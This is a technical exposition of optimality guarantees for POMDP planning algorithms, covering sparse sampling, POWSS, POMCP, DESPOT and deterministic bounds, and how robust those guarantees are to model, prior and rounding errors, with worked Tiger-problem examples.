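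- **True with probability at least 1 − δ.** The claim can fail, but the planner's random draws cause this with probability at most δ.
- **True in the limit.** The estimates approach the optimal values as computing time grows without end, with no statement about any particular finite time.

The failure probability δ applies to each search. If an agent searches again at every step and each search fails independently with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 63 per cent.

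### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a sampling method for fully observed problems. It also works for a POMDP if the planner treats beliefs as states and can update them exactly. From the current state, the planner calls the simulator C times for each action. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth D, and counts all later rewards as zero. It then backs up the values, using the average over the C samples in place of the expected value of the next state. The tree has about (|A|C)^D states at the bottom.

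C does not have to grow with the number of possible next states, because the planner needs only an average over them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration inequality, makes this precise. If C independent draws all lie in a range of width w, their average misses the true mean by more than λ with probability at most

2 exp(−2Cλ²/w²)

In the Tiger problem, the optimal value of any belief lies between −20 and 200, so w = 220. About 184,000 draws bring the average within 1 of the mean with probability 0.999. The same number would be enough if there were two billion possible next beliefs instead of two.

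The proof extends this from one average to the whole tree. Let R be the largest absolute reward and V_max = R/(1 − γ).

1. Suppose the planner knew the optimal values of the sampled states. At any one state and action, their average would then be within λ of the true mean, except with probability at most exp(−λ²C/V_max²).
2. The planner has only estimates of those values from the level below. If their error is at most α, the error one level up is at most γ(λ + α). The error at the fringe is at most V_max. If D is large enough that γ^D V_max is at most λ, the error at the root is at most λ/(1 − γ).
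3. All the averages in the tree have to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the union bound), which gives about (|A|C)^D exp(−λ²C/V_max²). The exponential term shrinks faster than the other factor grows, so a large enough C brings the product below any chosen δ.
4. The action with the highest estimate then loses at most 2λ/(1 − γ). A failed search can lose up to 2V_max, but this happens with probability at most δ. Replanning at every step multiplies the expected loss by at most 1/(1 − γ).

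Setting λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4 and δ = λ/R makes the total loss at most ε. Kearns and colleagues show that a sufficient number of samples is

C = (V_max²/λ²) × [ 2D ln(|A| D V_max²/λ²) + ln(R/λ) ]

This formula does not depend on the number of states, but for the Tiger problem with ε = 1 it gives a depth of 293 and about 2.2 × 10^17 samples per action, which makes a tree of about 10^5221 beliefs. The full tree with the same guarantee had 10^117 beliefs at its deepest level. Sampling can reduce the work only when an action has more than C possible outcomes, and each action in the Tiger problem has two. Even an easy problem with two actions, γ = 0.5, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.5 needs 545,000 samples per action at each of six levels, or about 10^36 samples in all.

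Errors deep in the tree matter less at the root, so the planner can sample less there. Kearns and colleagues suggest using γ^(2i)C samples at depth i, which reduces the running time to roughly its square root. This still leaves an exponential dependence on depth, and they prove that some such dependence is unavoidable for a planner that has only a simulator. Their example is a binary tree with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so finding it takes a number of simulator calls proportional to 2^H, where H is the depth of the tree. (The tree also has about 2^(H+1) states, so a method that scaled with the number of states would do no better.)

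The final guarantee for sparse sampling contains no δ. It bounds the expected loss of the whole procedure, averaged over both the planner's samples and the random outcomes the agent encounters, and step 4 already includes the loss from failed searches. In this sense, a sampling planner can be ε-optimal with certainty. But an individual search does not produce a certificate, because its estimate of the optimal value may be one of the rare bad ones, and the planner cannot detect when it is.

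### Beliefs as weighted samples

Sparse sampling over beliefs avoids listing every observation, but it still needs exact belief updates. Many planners avoid these too by representing a belief as a set of sampled states, called particles.

One way to update a set of particles is to simulate each one and keep those that produce the required observation. This fails when observations are continuous, because no two simulated observations are equal. Every belief after the first action then contains a single particle, so the planner treats the state as fully observable after that action, which is the QMDP assumption.

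*Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2020) demonstrates the problem on a variant of the Tiger problem. The observation is a number between 0 and 1, and after listening it falls in the correct half 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door ends the game with a reward of 10 or −10. Listening has a reward of −2, and waiting has a reward of −1 but gives no information. With three steps and γ = 0.95, listening is worth 4.65 and waiting 3.42. The matching method estimates waiting at 8.5 and listening at 7.5, so it selects waiting, and more samples do not correct the error.

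Their algorithm, partially observable weighted sparse sampling (POWSS), keeps every particle and multiplies its weight by O(s′, a, o), the probability of the observation in that particle's new state. Suppose that 55 of 100 particles have the tiger on the left. After a growl from the left, the weighted share on the left is

(55 × 0.85) / (55 × 0.85 + 45 × 0.15) = 0.874

The exact answer is 0.85, and the error comes from the uneven initial sample.

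The POWSS guarantee assumes finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a problem that ends after D steps. The planner must be able to simulate the problem and also calculate observation probabilities. There is one further condition. For any sequence of observations, take its probability given one particular path of hidden states, and divide it by its average probability over all paths. This ratio must never exceed some finite number d. Under these assumptions, all the estimated action values in the tree are within λ/(1 − γ) of the true ones, except with probability at most

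3|A| (3|A|C)^D exp(−Ct²), where t = λ/(3 V_max d) − 1/√C

and C is large enough to make t positive.

The formula again does not include the number of states, but d can depend on it. In the Tiger variant, d is at most 2, because the tiger has two equally likely positions and never moves. If a target could be hiding in any of 1,000 equally likely places and observations eventually revealed where, d would be close to 1,000. The smallest C that makes t positive would then be 250,000 times larger. The reason is that 100 particles, for example, would have a 90 per cent chance of all starting in the wrong place, which reweighting cannot correct.

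The bound is far from practical. It requires about 180 billion particles to rank listening above waiting with 99 per cent confidence. The published experiments include runs with 41 particles, and the bias and spread of their estimates both shrink as the number of particles rises.

A guarantee for the agent's actual reward needs another assumption. Lim and colleagues prove that the loss can be made at most ε if the agent searches again at every step and updates its real belief exactly between searches. The search itself can still use particles to approximate beliefs.

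Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, extend the result to a family of planners. A set of C weighted particles can serve as the state of a fully observed problem. With enough particles, this problem's optimal action values are within any chosen margin of the POMDP's, with probability at least 1 − δ. A planner can therefore apply any sampling method for fully observed problems. The method's error and failure probability add to those of the particle approximation, and each simulated step takes about C times as much computation.

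The same paper tests one such planner, Sparse-PFT, with one second of planning per step. On Laser Tag, it averaged −8.96, against −16.0 for POMCP, a well-known planner that matches observations instead of weighting particles. In Light Dark, where an agent must detour to a lit area to find out where it is, Sparse-PFT averaged 58.9 and POMCP averaged −14.9. These results support weighting, but they don't test the theorem on loss, because the agent used particles to update its real belief instead of computing the update exactly.

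### POMCP and convergence in the limit

POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, runs many simulations from the current belief. Each one starts from a sampled state and follows a single path through the tree. At every belief on the path, the planner picks the action with the highest score

average return so far + c √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the belief, n is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and c sets how strongly it favours actions it has rarely tried. The logarithm keeps growing, so the planner never stops trying any action. Silver and Veness use this to argue that the estimates converge to the optimal values in problems with discrete observations.

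This convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose c = 1 and the best action has had ten unlucky trials, which leave its average 1 below that of the leading action. The leading action's bonus is negligible because the planner has tried that action so often. The best action gets another trial only when its bonus, √(ln N / 10), reaches 1, which takes about 22,000 visits. After 20 unlucky trials with the same gap, it would take about 485 million visits.

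Such delays can compound from level to level. Somani and colleagues cite a worst-case result in which the number of simulations grows like a tower of D − 1 exponentials, exp(exp(...exp(1)...)). For D = 4 the tower is about 3.8 million, and for D = 5 it has more than 1.6 million digits. POMCP often performs well with far fewer simulations, but its theory gives no ε for the policy it has after any finite running time.

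### Planning for a fixed set of scenarios

A planner can also draw its random numbers once and compare all policies on the same draws. Kearns, Mansour and Ng's *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* does this with trees in which the simulator samples one outcome of each action at every node. Any policy follows one path through each tree, so the same trees can be used to evaluate every policy. The simulator tracks the hidden states and the policies use only the observations, so the planner never has to compute a belief.

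The required number of trees grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Tiger returns lie between −2,000 and 200, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that 16 million trees are enough to estimate the values of four policies to within 1 with 99 per cent probability. For a million policies, 46 million trees are enough. These figures exclude the error from cutting off later rewards. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate is within 2ε of the best in the class, though the best in the class may be far from optimal.

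DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) builds its search tree from K sampled scenarios. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event. The tree includes all actions but only the observations that occur in some scenario, so it has on the order of |A|^D K beliefs, compared with (|A||O|)^D in a full tree.

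The search keeps upper and lower bounds and chooses observations by a version of HSVI's excess uncertainty, but the bounds are on the best value for the sampled scenarios. In the Tiger problem with K = 5, there is a 1/16 probability that the tiger starts on the same side in all five scenarios. Opening the other door then appears to earn an immediate 10, although its true expected reward is −45. Closing the gap between the bounds in this tree would prove only that the policy is best for an unrepresentative sample.

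A large policy has more opportunities to exploit such accidents, so the DESPOT guarantee depends on policy size. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy π from the tree has a true value of at least

[(1 − α)/(1 + α)] V̂ − [R / ((1 + α)(1 − γ))] × [ln(4/δ) + |π| ln(KD|A||O|)] / (αK)

where V̂ is its average value over the scenarios, |π| is the number of beliefs in its policy tree, and α is any number between 0 and 1.

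In an example with R = 1, γ = 0.95, D = 90, three actions, two observations, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, no policy can be worth more than 20. For a policy with ten beliefs, the formula reduces V̂ by 18 per cent and then subtracts an amount that depends on K. When K = 500 it subtracts 47, which makes the bound useless. It subtracts 5.5 when K = 5,000 and 0.33 when K = 100,000.

Somani and colleagues also use the bound to guide the search. Their regularised version subtracts a penalty for each belief in the policy and falls back on a simple default policy wherever a larger plan's gain in value does not exceed its penalty. They prove that this finds a near-optimal policy with high probability if a small optimal policy exists.

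### Certain bounds from a partial tree

A search tree that leaves out most states and observations can still give bounds that hold with certainty, if the total probability of what it leaves out is known. Barenboim and Indelman's *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Guarantees* derives such upper and lower bounds by assuming the best and worst possible outcomes for everything left out.

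Take the three-step Tiger plan of listening twice and then opening a door if the growls agree. Suppose the tree contains the two histories in which they agree but omits the two in which they differ, which have a total probability of 0.255. The part of the plan in the tree contributes

−1 − 0.95 + 0.9025 × 0.745 × 6.678 = 2.54

The missing last reward is between −100 and 10. It is multiplied by 0.9025 × 0.255, so the plan's value must be between −20.47 and 4.84, which includes the true value of 2.31. If the planner specifies that the agent listens in the omitted cases, the missing reward is exactly −1 and the lower bound rises to 2.31.

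In general, let p_t be the probability of the histories that first leave the tree at step t. Their later rewards can differ by at most γ^t W in total, where W is the value range, so the gap for a fixed policy is at most

W × (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + ...)

The cut-off at the bottom of the tree counts as omitting all the remaining probability. To bound the optimal value instead of one policy's value, the planner backs up both bounds with a maximum over all actions.

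The same method can leave out hidden states. The planner multiplies the starting, transition and observation probabilities along each sampled path, adds up the results for distinct paths and treats the remaining probability as missing. It doesn't need to compute a full belief, but the bounds are valid only at the root. If the tree omits observations but keeps full beliefs, the bounds are valid at every belief in the tree.

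The bounds are valid however the planner selects the paths, so they can be added to POMCP or DESPOT. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, the extended version of the work, also gives a selection rule that is certain to reach the optimal value after finitely many simulations if the problem is finite and has a fixed number of steps.

Extensions published in 2026 apply to measures of risk as well as expected reward.

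Guaranteeing the error bound with certainty takes a lot of computation when there are many observations. With values between −20 and 200 and ε = 1, the tree can omit at most 0.48 per cent of the probability at the first step, even if it omits nothing later. It could omit 5.9 per cent at step 50 and all of it at step 106. If 1.5 million observations were equally likely, the planner would have to include more than 1.49 million of them after the first action. By contrast, 184,000 draws are enough to bring a sampled average within 1 of the mean with probability 0.999.

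The experiments fit this pattern. On five-step problems with one second of planning, Barenboim and Indelman used the trees that DESPOT and POMCP had built but chose the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound. On the Tiger problem, this raised DESPOT's average reward from 2.82 to 3.74 and POMCP's from 2.18 to 3.01, although the reported error ranges overlap. In these small problems, the search often proved within the second which action was optimal. On Laser Tag it could not, and the average rewards were slightly lower with the bounds, −5.29 instead of −5.10 for DESPOT and −3.97 instead of −3.92 for POMCP.

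The extended version also tests problems with 15 steps:

| Problem | POMCP | POMCP with actions chosen by the bounds | Bounds also guide the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
| RockSample | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
| Baby (a caregiver infers a baby's needs) | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |
| Navigate to Goal | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |

Plain POMCP did best on Navigate to Goal. A rule that assigns the worst-case value to every unexplored case can be too cautious when time is short. Valid bounds also do not guarantee a better action until they are tight enough to separate the actions.

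These methods also require different information about the problem. POMCP needs only a simulator, and DESPOT needs one whose random numbers it can fix in advance. POWSS also needs a way to calculate observation probabilities. The certain bounds require explicit starting, transition and observation probabilities, because the planner cannot calculate how much probability is missing without them. A simulator alone cannot supply these numbers. An outcome with a probability of one in a million has a 90 per cent chance of never occurring in 100,000 runs, in which case the runs would not show how bad it is.

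## Does the guarantee hold when the model or the arithmetic is inexact?

The certificate applies only to the model given to the search. If the real probabilities differ from the model's, the policy can earn less than the lower bound, and another policy can earn more than the upper bound, even when the gap between the bounds is small.

### The Tiger problem with the wrong hearing accuracy

Suppose a planner assumes that listening gives the right answer with probability 0.85. It finds the policy that opens a door once one side has been heard two more times than the other, and its upper and lower bounds on the value meet at 19.37. The table shows what this policy earns, starting from even odds, if the true accuracy is different.

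| True accuracy | Value of opening at a lead of two | Best possible value | Best lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −20.00 | −0.50 | three | 19.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.69 | 8.97 | three | 7.28 |
| 0.83 | 12.77 | 13.56 | three | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 19.37 | 19.37 | two | 0 |
| 0.90 | 33.14 | 33.14 | two | 0 |

If the true listening accuracy is 0.80, a policy with zero gap in the model loses about 7.3 in the real problem. At a lead of two, the agent puts its chance of being right at 97.0 per cent when it is actually 94.1 per cent, so it meets the tiger about twice as often as it expects. If the true accuracy is 0.75, opening a door at that lead has an expected reward of −1, the same as listening, so the policy does no better than listening forever.

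An error in the other direction loses no value here. The best lead changes from three to two at an accuracy of about 0.834, and at 0.90 the policy is still optimal, although the value computed from the model is far too low.

### A bound for any model error

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let η be the largest such distance, over all states and actions, between the true and assumed joint distributions of the next state and observation. In the Tiger problem with a true accuracy of 0.80, η is 0.05.

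1. A policy is a rule from histories to actions, so the same policy can run in both models, even if the beliefs it computes are wrong in one of them.
2. Replace the model's probabilities with the true ones at step t only. The rewards that follow can differ by at most W in total, where W is the value range, so the policy's value changes by at most γᵗηW.
3. Replacing the probabilities at every step in turn changes the value by at most γηW + γ²ηW + ... = γηW/(1 − γ).
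4. The true optimal value is at most this much above the model's, and the chosen policy's true value is at most this much below its value in the model.

The true loss is therefore at most

ε + 2γηW/(1 − γ)

If the rewards are also wrong by up to r, this adds 2r/(1 − γ).

Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) proves one for POMDPs with a fixed number of steps, and that lemma also covers policies that use the whole history.

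In the Tiger example, the correction is 0.95 × 0.05 × 2,200/0.05 = 2,090, which doubles to 4,180. No loss can exceed 2,200, so the bound is valid but uninformative.

### Why the bound is so loose

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of the problem to double counting. The standard proof charges for a fresh 5 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, and after 20 steps it has charged for all the probability there is. To avoid this, imagine running both models with shared random numbers, so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − η. The values can differ only after the first disagreement, which gives

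γηW / (1 − γ + γη)

For the Tiger problem this is 1,072 instead of 2,090.

No bound that uses only γ, η and W can be tighter. Suppose that in the model the agent collects the largest reward forever, but in reality it moves with probability η at each step into a state that gives the smallest reward forever. The difference in value then equals the formula above. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that such a bound cannot be tightened, and tries to improve how a simulator is trained instead.

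A sharper bound therefore requires more information about the problem. The POMDP simulation lemma above averages the model error over the states the policy visits. In the Tiger problem, the error matters only while the agent listens, which it does for 15.2 of the 20 discounted steps. This reduces the bound from 2,090 to about 1,590.

Most of the excess comes from W. A wrong growl never puts 2,200 at stake:

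| Situation when the agent listens | Value lost if the growl is wrong instead of right | Expected discounted number of such listens |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 21.7 | 7.80 |
| Lead of one on the tiger's side | 9.0 | 5.93 |
| Lead of one on the other side | 101.0 | 1.48 |

The values are based on an assumed accuracy of 0.85, and the counts on 0.80. Multiplying the entries in each row, adding the products, and multiplying the sum by 0.95 × 0.05 gives 17.7, which matches the drop from 19.37 to 1.69.

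Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity of Filter Kernels and Robustness Bounds*, replace W with a limit on how fast the optimal value changes between nearby beliefs. Their bounds allow for errors in the transitions and the observations at once. They also cover a continuous problem approximated by a finite grid, where the loss shrinks in proportion to the cell size.

This requires assuming that the hidden state changes enough to shrink earlier differences between beliefs. One version of the assumption requires a certain coefficient to be below 1, but for listening in the Tiger problem it is 2.4. To bring it below 1, the tiger would have to switch doors before each growl with a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71.

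### Models estimated from data

A planner who is unsure how accurate listening is can measure it, for instance by listening when the tiger's position is known. If 85 per cent of 1,900 test growls are correct, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.834 to 0.866, which is just narrow enough to conclude that a lead of two is best. The general correction, after doubling, comes down to 1 only if η is at most 1/83,600, which would take about 3.4 billion test growls. Evaluating the policy across the plausible models often takes much less work than relying on the general bound.

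Jordan and Kamgarpour estimate a model from a single run of random actions. They count how often each window of the last m actions and observations leads to each next observation, and plan with those frequencies. For a fixed window length, halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data, compared with sixteen times in earlier analyses. But the window length limits how small the guaranteed error can be, so greater precision eventually requires a longer window as well as more data.

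The test problem has two hidden states, three actions and two observations. At γ = 0.95, the constants are so large that the guarantee isn't useful until the window reaches 1,841 steps, and the required run length then has more than 7,600 digits. In the simulations, policies with windows of one to five steps approached the best value possible for their window length as the run grew longer.

The POMDP can also represent uncertainty about its own model. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) introduces the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the agent learns the model while it tracks the state and plans. With finitely many candidate models, this is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes which candidate is true.

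Suppose the accuracy is equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.85. Opening at a lead of two has an average value of 10.53, and opening at a lead of three has an average value of 12.61. An agent told the accuracy at the start would average 14.17, so the optimal value lies between 12.61 and 14.17. The agent can get part of the way to 14.17 by tracking how often two successive growls agree, which is 74.5 per cent of the time at an accuracy of 0.85 and 68 per cent at 0.80. A search can certify a policy for this larger problem, but the certificate applies to the average over the two candidate accuracies and gives no guarantee if the true accuracy is 0.75.

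### Deliberately simplified observation models

Sometimes an accurate model is too slow to use in planning. A robot may have a large neural network that predicts camera images, but need a smaller one for the thousands of predictions in a search. *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) bounds the error in a policy's value from planning with the simpler model when the agent still updates its real belief with the accurate one.

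Before planning, their method samples states and estimates how far apart the two observation models are at each. During the search, it weights these distances by the probability of reaching each state and adds them up along the tree as if they were a second reward. This gives an error bar for the value of each action without evaluating the more computationally demanding model. Because the method relies on samples, the error bars hold only with high probability.

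In the test problem, an agent must reach a goal without hitting a wall. In a lit area, the accurate model is a mixture of 1,126 Gaussian distributions and the simplified one is a single Gaussian. Planning was much faster with the simplified model, even counting the time to compute the bound. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound often changed the agent's decision and tended to steer it away from the lit area. This is cautious about the model, but it may not help the agent, whose observations are most precise there. The tests do not settle the question because they measure only planning time and how often decisions change.

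### Wrong starting beliefs

If only the starting belief is wrong, by a total variation distance of η₀, the same reasoning applies once instead of at every step, so the loss is at most ε + 2η₀W. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2021) gives a bound of this form.

If a Tiger agent assumes even odds when the tiger is actually on the left with probability 0.6, the bound on its loss is 440, but the actual loss is at most 0.6. The agent still earns 19.37 because its policy treats both sides alike, and no policy can earn more than 19.96 because V* is convex.

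Overconfidence causes a larger loss. An agent that starts out 97 per cent sure when the odds are really even opens a door at once and loses 45.97. But it makes this mistake only once, because opening a door resets the problem and leaves the agent with a correct belief.

In general, an agent can recover from a wrong starting belief in two ways. The state may change so much that its starting point no longer matters, or the observations may be informative enough to correct the belief. McDonald and Yüksel prove results for both:

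- **Changing states.** The expected distance between the true and mistaken beliefs is multiplied at each step by at most (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q). Here δ_T is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from two different states, and δ_Q is the same for observations. While the agent listens in the Tiger problem, δ_T = 0 and δ_Q = 0.3, so the factor is 1.7 and promises no forgetting.
- **Informative observations.** If the observation probabilities are different enough to tell all the states apart on average, the two sets of predictions about the state converge, though the theorem gives no rate. Listening meets this condition. A wrong prior acts like a fixed number of imaginary growls, and enough real ones outweigh it.

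The second result requires the assumed belief to give nonzero probability to every state that is really possible, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

The error from a mistaken prior also shrinks only on average, and a single observation can increase it. Suppose the correct lead is two and the agent's mistaken prior makes it three. The correct belief is then 0.970 and the agent's is 0.995, a distance of 0.0247 before rounding. If the next growl comes from the other side, the beliefs become 0.85 and 0.970, almost five times as far apart. Averaged over both possible growls, the distance falls only slightly, to 0.0242.

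When the expected distance does shrink by a constant factor, McDonald and Yüksel obtain a bound on the loss that does not depend on how wrong the prior was. If the distance halves at every step, γ is 0.95, and the optimal values span a tenth of W, the bound is about 0.38W. It is not smaller because the agent acts on its worst beliefs first, when discounting gives rewards the most weight. For long-run average reward, early mistakes have no weight, so the loss can vanish.

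With continuous states, how the error is measured also matters. A belief that places a target one millimetre from its true position is almost right if error is measured by the distance between states, but its total variation distance from the truth can be 1. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, show that the optimal cost is continuous in the prior under total variation, but can be discontinuous under measures based on the distance between states.

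### Approximate belief updates

An agent may also start with the right belief but update it inexactly, for example with a limited number of particles. If its computed belief is always within η_b of the correct one, each action's optimal value differs by at most η_b W between the two beliefs. An action that is optimal at the computed belief then loses at most 2η_b W at the correct one, and the loss over all steps is at most 2η_b W/(1 − γ).

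For a belief error of 0.05 in the Tiger problem, the bound on lost value is 4,400, but an error of that size need not reduce the value at all. The agent should listen when its exact belief is 0.85 and open a door when it is 0.970, so if it opens whenever its computed belief exceeds 0.91, it acts optimally despite errors of up to 0.059. An agent that runs a finite-state controller doesn't have this problem because it doesn't compute beliefs.

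### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so even 0.85 has a small error. This is a model error with η below 10⁻¹⁶. The general correction for the Tiger problem, which was useless for a misjudged sensor, is then negligible, at less than 10⁻¹¹. Rounding errors of up to e in each backup add at most e/(1 − γ) to the error in a bound, or 20e at γ = 0.95.

Rounding can invalidate both bounds. A computed upper bound can fall slightly below V*, and a computed lower bound can fall slightly above the value of its policy. This matters when ε is tiny, when two actions are almost tied, or when γ is very close to 1. Some POMDP methods solve linear programs in their backups, and the solvers often accept constraint violations of around 10⁻⁶. At γ = 0.99999, errors of that size in every backup can add up to 0.1.

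The usual remedy for rounding error is directed rounding, in which a program rounds down when it computes lower bounds and up when it computes upper bounds. Standard processors support both modes. The program must also account for signs, because rounding a probability down raises its product with a negative value. Adding 100 to every reward in the Tiger problem avoids this by making all the rewards nonnegative.

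*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) combines directed rounding with a machine-checked proof. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a goal in a Markov decision process (MDP), where the agent sees the state. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and derived fast executable code from it in steps that Isabelle also checked. The code was competitive with leading unverified tools.

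They went to this trouble because the published pseudocode of one supposedly sound algorithm had an omission that affected one of 78 benchmark models, and an existing implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards failed to converge on some inputs. Earlier projects had verified value iteration and policy iteration for discounted MDPs, but their executable versions used exact arithmetic and were too slow to compete.

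The verified solvers that Kohlen and colleagues survey all handle MDPs, not POMDPs. Even a verified POMDP solver would guarantee only the calculation from the model it is given. If that model had an accuracy of 0.85, the solver would still return 19.37 for a Tiger problem whose true accuracy is 0.80.

A planner can also check only the solver's answer, not the solver itself. If a proposed upper bound is at least as high as its own backup at every belief the agent can reach, repeated backups can only lower it towards V*, so it is valid however the solver found it. For the Tiger problem, four numbers are enough: 19.50 at even odds, 21.57 at a lead of one, 25.21 at a lead of two, and 28.53 at any larger lead. A planner can check with exact fractions that a backup raises none of them. Solving the controller's three linear equations exactly gives a lower bound of 19.37, so the two bounds certify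 a gap of 0.13.
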